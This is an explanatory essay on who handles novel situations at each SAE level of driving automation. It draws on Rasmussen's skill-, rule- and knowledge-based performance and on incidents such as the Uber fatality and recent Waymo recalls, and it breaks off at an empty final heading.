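# The human role in novel situations at high levels of driving automation

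## Who does what at each level of driving automation?

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to perform part or all of the driving of a road vehicle continuously, which excludes momentary interventions such as emergency braking. It ranges from keeping a set distance from the car ahead to carrying passengers across a city with nobody at the wheel. Engineers use the term automated driving system (ADS) only for hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged.

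Such systems now handle most ordinary traffic in the places where companies run them. They still fail in novel situations, where the driver, human or machine, has no learned response or stored rule that fits. For example, a road crew may close a lane without warning and set out cones that lead traffic across a solid line that drivers may not normally cross. Someone then has to work out a plan from the goal of getting past without hitting anyone. Usually this is still a person, though not always one in the vehicle. Whether people can do this reasoning with the time and information they get depends first on which job the design leaves them.

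The usual terms for those jobs come from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. Its classification, J3016, dates from January 2014 and took most of its levels from the German Federal Highway Research Institute. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021), which a standards shop still lists as the latest. SAE wrote it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) explains that the two bodies clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project record of the German standards body DIN.

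### The driving task and its limits

Driving involves three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to travel. Tactical effort is manoeuvring through traffic, which includes choosing a speed, changing lanes and deciding to overtake. Operational effort is making the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane. SAE International excludes strategic effort and calls the rest the dynamic driving task. The two main parts of this task are the sustained control of steering and speed, and watching the road and responding to it. The second part covers detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, then preparing a response and carrying it out. The task also includes planning manoeuvres and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures.

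Fallback is the response when a fault stops the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was designed for. SAE treats it as a separate function from driving because a system that can do one cannot necessarily do the other. For example, an ADS may drive on a motorway for hours but be unable to stop safely by itself when a radar fails and there is no hard shoulder.

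The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, including roads, speeds, weather and light. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a fenced seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on prescribed roads. The manufacturer sets these limits, sometimes for commercial rather than technical reasons. A novel situation can arise well inside them. For example, a lane may be closed on a mapped road in sunny weather while the vehicle is travelling at a permitted speed.

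When a trip cannot or should not go on, the vehicle needs to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The minimal risk manoeuvre is what the system does by itself to get there. It may pull onto the shoulder and switch on the hazard lights, or stop where it is. Because "minimal" is relative to the circumstances, a car stopped in a live lane can satisfy the definition.

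### The six levels

The level depends on the answers to three questions about these functions and a fourth about whether the operational design domain is limited. It is limited at Levels 1 to 4 but not at Level 5.

| Level | Who controls steering and speed? | Who watches and responds? | Who takes over when the system cannot continue? | The person's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
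| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system, one function each | Driver | Driver | Driver, supervising |
| 2: partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Driver, supervising |
| 3: conditional driving automation | ADS | ADS | Fallback-ready user | Fallback-ready user, then driver |
| 4: high driving automation | ADS | ADS | ADS | Passenger, or nobody on board |
| 5: full driving automation | ADS | ADS | ADS | Passenger, or nobody on board |

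Levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars. The same vehicle may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 function for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and its owner's role changes whenever she switches between them. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and SAE concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. The table therefore records intended roles, so a fallback-ready user who has fallen asleep still counts as the fallback-ready user in SAE's terms.

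Even a Level 5 system is allowed to stop driving in floods or white-out snow that a skilled human couldn't handle either. Level 5 is still a long way off. In Auto.cz's *Autonomní řízení úrovně 5 je utopie, víme to od začátku, říká inženýr*, Gabriel Seiberth, an engineer at the development company EDAG, describes it as the logical upper end of the taxonomy and says nobody meant it as a development goal.

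### From supervisor to passenger

Up to Level 2, the person is the driver, even with both hands off the wheel. The system recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to watch all of it and step in without being prompted.

At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road because the ADS does all the monitoring. The driver becomes the fallback-ready user, who must be qualified to drive and able to respond to a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene"). SAE calls this state "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring by comparing it to noticing a ringing telephone without having watched it. After the request, the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds. SAE requires only "sufficient time" for an appropriate response and sets no figure, which leaves open what the person can do in that time. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*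 (Fernández Llorca, 2021) describes the Level 3 driver as assisting the system, a reversal of the roles at Levels 1 and 2.

At Level 4, responsibility for the fallback moves from the person to the ADS. Someone in the driver's seat on a motorway may sleep, and if she does not wake when the motorway ends, the ADS has to bring the car to a safe stop. It may alert her that her exit is near, but the car's safety does not depend on her response. Nobody on board therefore needs to be able to drive, and the car can travel with no one on board.

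SAE distinguishes two ways for a distant person to help a driverless vehicle. In remote assistance, the person gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation that the ADS cannot manage, and the ADS keeps driving. For example, if a vehicle stops before an object that looks too big to drive over, an assistant might see through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tell the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and can overrule the ADS. A feature that sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3, even if no one is in the vehicle. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver in this scheme, because she only changes the conditions that the ADS has to detect.

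### One closed lane at three levels

Who has to deal with the closed lane depends on the level of automation. With a Level 2 system engaged, the driver is fully responsible. The system may brake for the cones, follow them, or stay in its lane and steer at the barrier. The driver has to notice which it is doing and find a way round. Her one advantage, if she has been supervising as she should, is that she has already seen the road workers' van, the brake lights ahead and the gap in the oncoming traffic.

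At Level 3, the ADS has to recognise that it cannot deal with the closure, and the person then has to deal with it. In SAE's example, a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene and issues a request, and the user, who may have been reading until then, takes over and drives around the wreck. The user must also judge whether to drive on or stop. If the user does not respond, the vehicle may carry out what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, such as a controlled stop in its own lane with the hazard lights on, but SAE does not require this function.

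Under this division, if the ADS misclassifies the cones and issues no request, nobody else has the job of catching the mistake. SAE expects the fallback-ready user to notice an obvious fault in the vehicle, such as a burst tyre, but its definitions do not require her to watch the road.

SAE gives almost exactly this case as an example for Level 4. A driverless vehicle encounters unannounced roadworks within its operational design domain and signals to a remote human that it cannot get past. She supplies a new path around the site, and the ADS follows it. The passenger does not have to solve anything. If the vehicle has stopped safely, the remote human does not have to respond within a few seconds either, although other road users may have to deal with a stationary car. SAE no longer expects any user to intervene in the driving at Level 4, but in this example a person still has to find the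 way around the roadworks.

### What is on the road in late 2026

Most of the driving automation available to private buyers in Europe is supervised. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* describes three examples: Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which reached the Netherlands in April 2026, Ford's hands-free BlueCruise, and a BMW motorway assistant that works at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes automatically. All three require the driver to watch the road at all times. The supervisor's job is getting harder. In January 2026, a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe decided that Level 2 systems may begin a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's prior approval, though the driver remains responsible for the outcome. Experts cited in Origo's *Megdöbbentő döntést hozott az ENSZ, az autók átvehetik az irányítást az emberektől!* (2026) think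 it is unrealistic to expect an idle onlooker to take over driving within a fraction of a second.

Level 3 driving has become less available since it reached the market. Honda sold the first Level 3 car in 2021, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a reference article in the Russian daily Kommersant. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in May 2022 with Drive Pilot, which at first worked only in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h. American buyers could use it on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and below 40 mph, for a $2,500 annual subscription, as Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes left it out of the renewed S-Class in 2026. The company's technical director, Jörg Burzer, now concedes that it came too early, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští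 Mercedes-Benz*.

BMW offered its counterpart, Personal Pilot L3, from 2024 to the middle of 2026. It worked in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway, also at up to 60 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. BMW cited weak demand when it dropped the feature from the facelifted 7 Series, but Padeanu (2026) adds in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that development continues. A third group, Stellantis, shelved its Level 3 system before selling it, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

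The reasons were mostly commercial. Drive Pilot needed duplicate steering, brakes and power supply so that a single fault would not leave the car out of control, but buyers got little use out of it. As a result, BMW and Mercedes customers practised being fallback-ready users in a narrow setting, much of it slow motorway traffic. Mercedes is working on a version that works at up to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 36 metres during each second of a takeover, compared with 17 metres at 60 km/h.

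The best-known Level 4 service is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which began carrying passengers without a driver in 2020. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) explains why its cars do not count as Level 5, a level no system had reached by early 2026. *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The institute also found the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles inadequate. Even with perfect data, a crash rate averaged over all miles mostly measures ordinary driving, so it could be very low while the cars handled rare situations badly.

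Manufacturers have begun to use "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" for systems that work in more places but still require the driver to supervise them. SAE rules out such qualified levels because they blur the division of roles between driver and system, which the numbers are meant to make clear.

### What the levels leave out

More fundamentally, human factors researchers object that the levels divide up the work but do not describe how a person and a machine manage it together. David Kaber of North Carolina State University reviewed such objections in the opening paper of a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World Online's summary, they include that levels of automation do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and that they address the wrong design question. Kaber would give the person at Level 3 more to do than SAE does, including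 some monitoring of the road and the system. In a commentary on Kaber's paper, John Lee doubts that refining the single perspective of "who does what" will be enough for designers.

In the closed-lane example, the table shows that the fallback-ready user takes over. It doesn't cover what the display shows her about the cones, whether the car is braking while she looks up, or how recently she last drove. These details may well determine whether she gets past safely, and all of them can differ between two cars at the same level. Fernández Llorca lists related gaps, such as the lack of requirements for a safe transition between levels and for what should happen when a Level 3 driver does not respond.

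SAE International replies that J3016 "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". It is an agreed way of sorting features, and a higher level does not mean a better or safer feature. Fernández Llorca accepts that the levels have gaps but would rather improve them than start again. Thomas Sheridan, who helped to invent levels of automation decades earlier, writes in his commentary on Kaber that a science of dividing functions between people and machines may be unattainable, and that design will continue to rely largely on experience and trial and error. If he is right, it is unfair to criticize a classification for not being a design method.

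That seems a sound defence of the document, but less so of how others use it. Fernández Llorca notes that more and more legal frameworks adopt the levels. Once a legislator attaches duties to being "fallback-ready", somebody has to show that a person in that position can be ready to take over. Mary Cummings, another commentator, points to where this is most doubtful. She expects self-driving cars to remain only partly capable, and potentially very dangerous, until they can handle uncertainty at least as well as people do when no stored rule fits and a driver needs knowledge-based reasoning.

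## What does an unfamiliar situation demand of a driver?

Knowledge-based performance is one of three kinds of human performance that Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, distinguished in 1983. He was writing about the operators of industrial plants such as nuclear power stations. These plants ran automatically as long as everything went to plan, and the operators maintained them and dealt with unforeseen events. Designers wanted to predict how operators would perform in rare emergencies, but most of their models described routine control. The operators were in much the same position as someone who has to get an automated car past a closed lane.

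### Skills, rules and knowledge

Skill-based performance is smooth, practised control that runs without conscious attention, such as following a bend. Rasmussen argued that the senses are too slow to correct complex, rapid movements step by step, so people anticipate using an internal picture of how their surroundings behave, and use their senses mainly to keep that picture up to date. A driver usually can't explain how she holds her lane, but she can adjust her driving as a whole with a thought such as "careful, the road is slippery".

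Rule-based performance combines such skills in a familiar situation. The driver recognises a stop sign and follows a stored rule to slow down, stop at the line, look and then go. She may have learned the rule from experience or an instructor, or worked it out in advance. She can put the rule into words, unlike a skill.

Rasmussen thought that people in familiar surroundings mostly follow rules that have worked before. Their behaviour is directed towards a goal, but the rules control it, and often they never state the goal. For example, a driver who stops at a red light rarely thinks about collisions. Following rules is efficient because many goals can be reached only after a long series of actions, and a person who corrected herself only by comparing the final result with the goal would be searching blindly. The drawback is that such rules reflect how things behaved in the past, and a person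 can follow one for years without knowing why it works.

When no stored rule fits the situation, a driver has to work from her goal, and her performance becomes knowledge-based. She analyses the situation, states what she wants to achieve, thinks of possible plans and tests them against the goal. She can test a plan by trying it out or by running through it in a mental model, her internal representation of how the parts of the situation affect one another. Trial and error is a poor method in traffic, so she depends heavily on the model.

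This kind of thinking is laborious. People can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once, so they have to work through a network of causes one link at a time. According to Rasmussen, they prefer chains of simple steps and seldom go back to develop an alternative. They can reduce the effort by grouping details into larger units, describing the problem more abstractly, or finding a similar problem they already know how to solve.

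### Signals, signs and symbols

People can use the same information differently at each level. Rasmussen's example is a flowmeter on a control panel. An operator who is holding the flow at a set value treats the needle as a signal, a continuous quantity to track. She only needs to see how far the flow has drifted and bring it back.

She can also treat the needle's position as a sign, which prompts an action based on convention or past experience. If the valve is open and the needle is off the set value, she adjusts the flow. If the valve is closed and the needle still shows a flow, she recalibrates the meter.

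Suppose she recalibrates the meter and the needle still shows a flow. She has no rule for this, so she has to treat the reading as a symbol, meaning information about how the pipe, valve and meter work together. She can then ask what would make a meter show a flow behind a closed valve, such as a leak.

The instrument is the same, but what the operator expects and wants from it has changed. A sign can select or modify a rule, but it does not explain why the action works, so she cannot use it to predict what a system will do after an unfamiliar disturbance. The rule "needle up, valve closed, recalibrate" works as long as the meter is the faulty part. If there is a leak, an operator who keeps following the rule will keep adjusting a meter that is reading correctly.

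### Looking for a rule that isn't there

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open, and part of its core melted. Rasmussen took his illustration from the operators' later testimony to Congress. One of them, Frederick, had seen a high water level on a gauge and concluded that the system held too much water, because a high level meant that in the emergency procedure. He testified that the instruments suited the emergencies their designers had anticipated but could lead an operator to wrong conclusions in other emergencies.

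His colleague Faust described a crew choosing between several procedures, though nobody had written one for what was happening. He said, "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by".

This testimony came after the event from people with an obvious interest in explaining themselves, so it is better as an illustration than as proof. But the difficulty it describes is real. Someone searching for a rule cannot tell whether none exists or she has not found it yet. Trained operators have good reason to expect a procedure for most events, and no instrument shows them when to stop looking.

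Drivers can also keep following a rule after it has stopped applying. Hale, Stoop and colleagues (1988), in *Traffic Safety Theory & Research Methods*, describe an Englishman living in the Netherlands who drove home from a party with English-speaking friends. His car was parked on the left of a one-way street, so he set off on the left, and he stayed there after turning into a two-way street. About 300 metres later, a car came straight at him. He flashed his lights and cursed the other driver, believing him to be a drunk going the wrong way down a one-way street. He took at least 15 seconds to realise that the mistake was his own.

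The Englishman did have a suitable rule, since he had lived in the country for two years, but he also used the wrong rule to interpret the evidence against it. Hale and colleagues suggest that people use the lowest level at which they have an appropriate rule, and move up when they have none or when a check fails. His check should have failed as soon as he saw the headlights, but he had a ready explanation for them.

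The same paper lists what a road user needs to stay in control: a suitable rule, enough information to choose it, enough information to notice when it stops working, time to do both, and objectives for judging the result. In a novel situation the driver lacks a suitable rule by definition, so she depends even more on time and information.

### A tree across the lane

Suppose a driver is alone on a country road with one lane in each direction. She comes round a bend and finds a fallen tree across her lane. The opposite lane is free, but to get past she would have to cross a solid centre line, which drivers may not normally do.

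Her first responses need little thought. She brakes and keeps the car straight, using the centre line and the verge as signals for her position. Then she applies her rules, taking the tree as a sign to stop and switch on the hazard lights, and the solid line as a sign to stay on her own side. If the line were broken, she could use her rule for passing a parked van, which is to look, indicate and go round. Because it is solid, her rules require her to wait behind the tree until somebody removes it.

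She has to state her goal before she can get any further. "Get past the tree" is too narrow because it excludes turning back. "Get home without hitting anyone" is better because it leaves several plans open and gives her a way to judge them.

She also has to ask what the line is for. Rasmussen described technical systems at several levels of abstraction, from physical form up to purpose, and noted that different physical arrangements can serve the same purpose. Physically, the line is a strip of paint. Its purpose on this stretch is presumably to keep drivers out of the oncoming lane where they can't see far enough ahead to use it safely. For a driver who thinks of it this way, the line is a symbol. It warns her that her view may be too short, but she can also infer from it that she could get the same protection by making sure nothing is coming.

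Next she has to predict what will happen if she crosses. If passing the tree means driving 30 metres in the opposite lane at 15 km/h, it will take her about seven seconds, and a car approaching at 80 km/h covers roughly 160 metres in that time. If she can see 300 metres of empty road, she will be back in her own lane before a car that appears as she pulls out can reach her. If the road disappears round another bend after 100 metres, such a car could reach the tree in under five seconds.

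An oncoming driver would probably brake, but she needs a reason to rely on him to do so. Rasmussen observed that people predict each other mostly from intentions, motives and common sense about what others can do, and hardly at all from physical causes. She might reason that someone coming round the bend will not expect a car in his lane and may be looking at the tree.

Her plan depends on how far ahead she can see. If she can see a long way, she can check her mirrors, indicate, cross at walking pace or a little faster, and return to her lane as soon as she is clear of the branches. If she can't, she might turn round, or stay put and phone for help. She should also decide beforehand what to do if headlights appear when she is halfway past.

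Once she has chosen, she does most of the remaining work at the lower levels, checking the mirrors by rule and steering round the branches by skill. The knowledge-based part may have taken half a minute. She could take that long because the tree was not moving, her car had stopped, and she had seen the road for herself.

### How a task is done and which task it is

Rasmussen's three levels are easy to confuse with another set of three. In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into strategic, tactical and control tasks, which closely match the strategic, tactical and operational effort in SAE's definitions. Michon and Kuiken (1992), in *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, call Michon's three tasks planning and navigation, manoeuvring, and vehicle control.

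Michon's levels describe which task the driver is doing, and Rasmussen's describe how she does it. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues, 2017) follows earlier work by Hale in treating the two as roughly independent, so a driver can in principle do any task at any of Rasmussen's levels. The paper gives examples of every combination.

| Task | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
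|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Daily commute | Choosing between familiar routes | Finding the way in a foreign town |
| Tactical | Familiar junction | Passing another car | Controlling a skid on ice |
| Control | Following the road round a corner | Driving an unfamiliar car | Learner's first lesson |

The two schemes are distinct, because the same task can be skill-based for one driver and not for another. A learner in her first lesson has to think about the clutch, which her instructor operates without noticing. The schemes are easy to merge because most control tasks are skill-based and strategic ones tend to involve more thought. Boer and Hoedemaeker's *Modeling Driver Behavior with Different Degrees of Automation* refers to "skill based driving tasks", which makes the level sound like a property of the task.

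The skid is harder to classify. A driver who has practised on a skid pan may correct it by skill, but one who has never skidded is unlikely to have time to reason about tyre grip before the car leaves the road. For the inexperienced driver, "knowledge-based" describes what the situation demands, which she may not be able to supply.

Passing the fallen tree is a tactical task that the driver performs at the knowledge-based level. If she decides to turn back and find another road, the task becomes strategic, and she may still have no rule for it. The SAE levels divide driving by task. At Level 3 the ADS takes over the tactical and operational tasks, but a novel situation can turn a tactical task into a reasoning problem at any moment. We therefore cannot tell how much reasoning will be left for the person just by knowing which tasks the system performs.

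### Expertise and uncertainty

Mary Cummings's *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) extends Rasmussen's scheme by adding expertise as a fourth level above knowledge and arranging all four levels along a scale of uncertainty. She defines uncertainty as the inability to determine a situation precisely, often because information is missing or poor. It can come from the surroundings, such as birds near an airport, or from the people and machines themselves, such as an iced-up sensor.

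Cummings takes her examples from aviation. Keeping an aircraft on its heading and altitude is skill-based. Looking up and following the procedure for an engine warning light is rule-based. In January 2009, a US Airways captain with no working engines had to choose between landing at a nearby airport and landing in the Hudson River. Cummings classes his quick mental simulation of the options as knowledge-based. It resembles the reasoning about the tree, but the captain had far less time and could not wait.

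In her account, expertise requires experience under widely different and uncertain conditions, not just repetition. A pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many system failures over the same period. Experts can assess a situation quickly by judgement and intuition, without working through every possible plan. If this also applies to driving, someone who has commuted for twenty years may be highly practised but still have little expertise in dealing with closed lanes and fallen trees.

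Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives a driving example for each level:

- **Skill:** keeping the car between the lane lines.
- **Rule:** stopping at a stop sign.
- **Knowledge:** recognising a stop sign that leaves partly cover.
- **Expertise:** deciding what to do where several traffic signs contradict each other.

She uses the scale to argue that machine learning has so far succeeded only at its lower end. In a shorter article, *Informing Autonomous System Design*, Cummings (2018) presents the framework to help people from different technical backgrounds divide work between humans and machines.

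The uncertainty scale helps designers focus on the quality of the driver's information. If the driver cannot see past the bend, she cannot work out whether a lorry is coming by reasoning better about the purpose of centre lines. She has to move, listen, wait or ask someone.

But uncertainty is different from novelty. A driver approaching a familiar junction may be unsure whether the car in the side road will pull out, but she has a practised rule for that, which is to ease off and cover the brake. On a straight road in daylight, she might see the tree, the line and a kilometre of empty tarmac with no uncertainty, yet have no stored rule for getting past the tree.

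The half-hidden stop sign also shows the difference. Most drivers recognise it from its shape and colour and stop as usual. They do not state a goal or compare plans, so by Rasmussen's definition this looks more like rule-based performance with a poor view. An expert who sees at once what to do may likewise be using a rule learned from similar cases, in which case the situation is not novel to her. Cummings's scale seems better as a guide to where people need help than as a strict ordering of how they think.

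### Blurred boundaries

Rasmussen warned that his levels "are not alternatives but interact" in ways that his diagram barely showed. The driver at the tree holds the brake by skill while she obeys one rule and questions another. Someone reasoning about a plan can also slip back into a routine she has practised too well, for instance by pulling out as if to overtake and accelerating towards the bend.

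The boundary between skill-based and rule-based behaviour is not sharp either. Rasmussen wrote that it depends on the person's training and attention. Cummings describes the whole scale as a continuum without clear thresholds. Hale and colleagues suggest that behaviour at all three levels consists of if-then rules, which differ in how general they are. Even at the highest level, people have rules for finding things out, such as asking a policeman when lost in an English city.

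If they are right, nobody ever acts entirely without rules. The driver at the tree may have a general rule that when two instructions conflict, she should ask what each of them is for. That would not make her task much easier, because she would know how to look for an answer but would still have to find it. The objection therefore does not remove the practical difference between a rule that specifies an action and one that calls for more thinking.

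Novelty depends on who is driving. Hale and colleagues point out that no two road users have the same repertoire of rules, although drivers with similar experience share a lot. A forestry worker may already have passed a dozen fallen trees. If the local traffic code allows drivers to cross a solid line to get round an obstruction, a driver who remembers that exception can apply it, but one who has forgotten it has to work out what to do. The second driver to arrive may copy the first. An observer therefore can't tell from a photograph of the road whether the situation is novel for the driver, and a designer can't be sure that a situation the automation can't handle will be familiar to the person who has to take over.

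This also makes knowledge-based performance hard to measure. Rasmussen noted that experiments are best suited to studying skills and rules, because researchers can repeat the task with well-practised people. He thought it very difficult to study how overlearned routines interfere when a situation calls for reasoning. A fallen tree in a driving simulator poses the same problem because it can fully surprise each participant only once. By the second run, she already has a rule for it.

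## Why do automated driving systems fail in unfamiliar situations?

The driver at the fallen tree worked out a plan by asking what the painted line was for. An ADS usually has no step for considering this. It calculates where things are, where they may go next and how bad each possible path would be. If one of these calculations leaves out something important, the vehicle can drive smoothly into a place where it should not be.

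### From sensor data to a path

Most systems divide the work into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects. Cameras supply colour and texture, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. The software uses these readings to estimate each object's position, size, speed and class (such as car, cyclist or cone), and places the object on a detailed map of the lanes.

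Prediction extends this list a few seconds into the future. For each moving object, the software calculates several possible paths and a probability for each. Planning then generates many candidate paths for the vehicle itself, gives each one a cost and picks the cheapest. A simplified cost might be:

cost = *a* × collision risk + *b* × rule-breaking + *c* × delay + *d* × discomfort

Engineers choose the weights *a* to *d*, or a model learns them from examples of human driving. The vehicle follows the path with the lowest score for a fraction of a second, then the cycle repeats.

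If the penalty were 50 points for crossing a solid line and one point for each second of waiting, a vehicle behind the fallen tree would wait 50 seconds and then cross. It would do this both on a straight road and just before a blind bend, unless its engineers had also added a penalty for being unable to see far ahead.

Each step uses the result of the one before, so an early mistake can make later results wrong even when the later calculations are correct. For example, a vehicle on a tow hitch may point one way and travel another, so its orientation is a poor predictor of its path. Waymo once issued a recall because its software could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Some newer systems use one large network trained to go from sensor data to a path. This avoids fixed handovers between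 steps, but it can make the cause of a mistake harder to find.

### An object that kept changing class

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at roughly 44 mph and was about 110 metres away, around four times the distance it needed to stop on a dry road.

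Uber's software classed the woman crossing the road variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her steady movement across the road to predict where she was going. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms, and this used up most of the remaining time.

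Uber's software needed a stable label for an object before it could make a useful prediction, whereas a driver who saw only a dark shape moving towards her lane could have braked without deciding what it was. The car's safety driver was looking at her phone. Cummings counts the crash among those in which automated perception failed and an inattentive person did not realise that the car still needed their judgement.

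Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and this design is no longer in use. The later cases differ because the vehicles often had much of the information they needed.

### Overtaking the police

On 6 November 2026, a Waymo robotaxi came up behind California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, a patrol car switches on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. The usual purpose is to open a gap in the traffic so crews can remove debris or clear a crash (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer swerved in front of the car to force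 it to slow down.

The car was trying to get around the patrol vehicles, so its sensors had presumably detected them. Its behaviour would have been reasonable behind a slow lorry, which suggests that the software applied an overtaking rule where a different one was needed. This is an inference from the manoeuvre, and the car's logs might show another cause.

Hogan had no rule for traffic breaks either when he first encountered one. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind because he reasoned that an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want to be overtaken. This rough idea of what the police wanted was enough for him to act on without knowing what lay ahead.

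On 8 May 2026, a Waymo crashed at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. It had stopped at an officer's signal, but cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. These details come from an account of Waymo's recall filing in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on AutoSpies, a minor car site. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms the outline. A federal crash record reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same crash, an 8 mph collision in Austin with no reported injuries.

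The rule "go when the way is clear" works at most intersections, but it fails when a lorry hides an officer who has ordered a driver to stop. The driver knows the order still applies because she understands it as an instruction from someone managing the traffic, and she has no reason to think he has changed his mind.

### Rules without their purposes

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this, and also not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the new software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The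 car then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

Both rules are sensible, and the situation was not novel, since the software had a suitable rule and had begun to follow it. A driver who knows why the bus has stopped would be unlikely to conclude that she is delaying it. In Austin, one Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

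A similar failure occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Slowing down is the right response to a wet road because it preserves grip, but it does not help much if the water is deep enough to float the car. The system had detected the hazard, but its plan did not account for what deep water does to a vehicle.

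Failures at closed lanes are harder to diagnose. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars entered freeway work zones at speed, and in one group of incidents they drove between the cones that marked the closure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone. Better perception would address a failure to recognise the closure, but it wouldn't be enough if the software recognised the closure and entered anyway.

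The second fault could arise if the planner mainly scores the risk of hitting nearby objects. It may then choose an empty closed lane because that lane contains fewer objects than the queue beside it. But the lane is closed so that people can work there, and workers or machines may be around the next bend.

### When no alarm goes off

These mistakes would matter less if the car could reliably detect situations it can't handle. It could slow down, stop somewhere safe or request help from a person, but each of these responses depends on the software first detecting that something is wrong.

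In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo that drove through a freeway work zone with police in pursuit. Slade told reporters there were signs and lights and that the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The passengers understood that something had gone badly wrong well before the car left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

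Part of the difficulty is how classifiers calculate confidence. A typical network gives each possible class a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If three classes score 5, 1 and 1, the usual formula (raise *e* to each score, then divide by the total) gives the first class about 96%. This percentage reflects only how well the first class fits compared with the other two. An object unlike anything in the training data can therefore receive a high percentage because the other classes fit even worse.

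Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but they must decide how sensitive to make it. A check that is too lax lets the car drive into a road closure, while one that is too strict stops it for shadows and plastic bags. If a fleet stops all at once, it can block traffic across a city, as happened when Waymo cars shut down during a San Francisco power cut.

The June recall illustrates this dependence. Waymo's new software slows the car and improves its response to emergency vehicles when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. The software no longer has to confirm that it is in one, but it still has to detect some sign of construction. In a traffic break, an approaching car can detect little more than a patrol vehicle moving strangely, which could be one reason the November incident occurred after this repair.

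### What examples leave out

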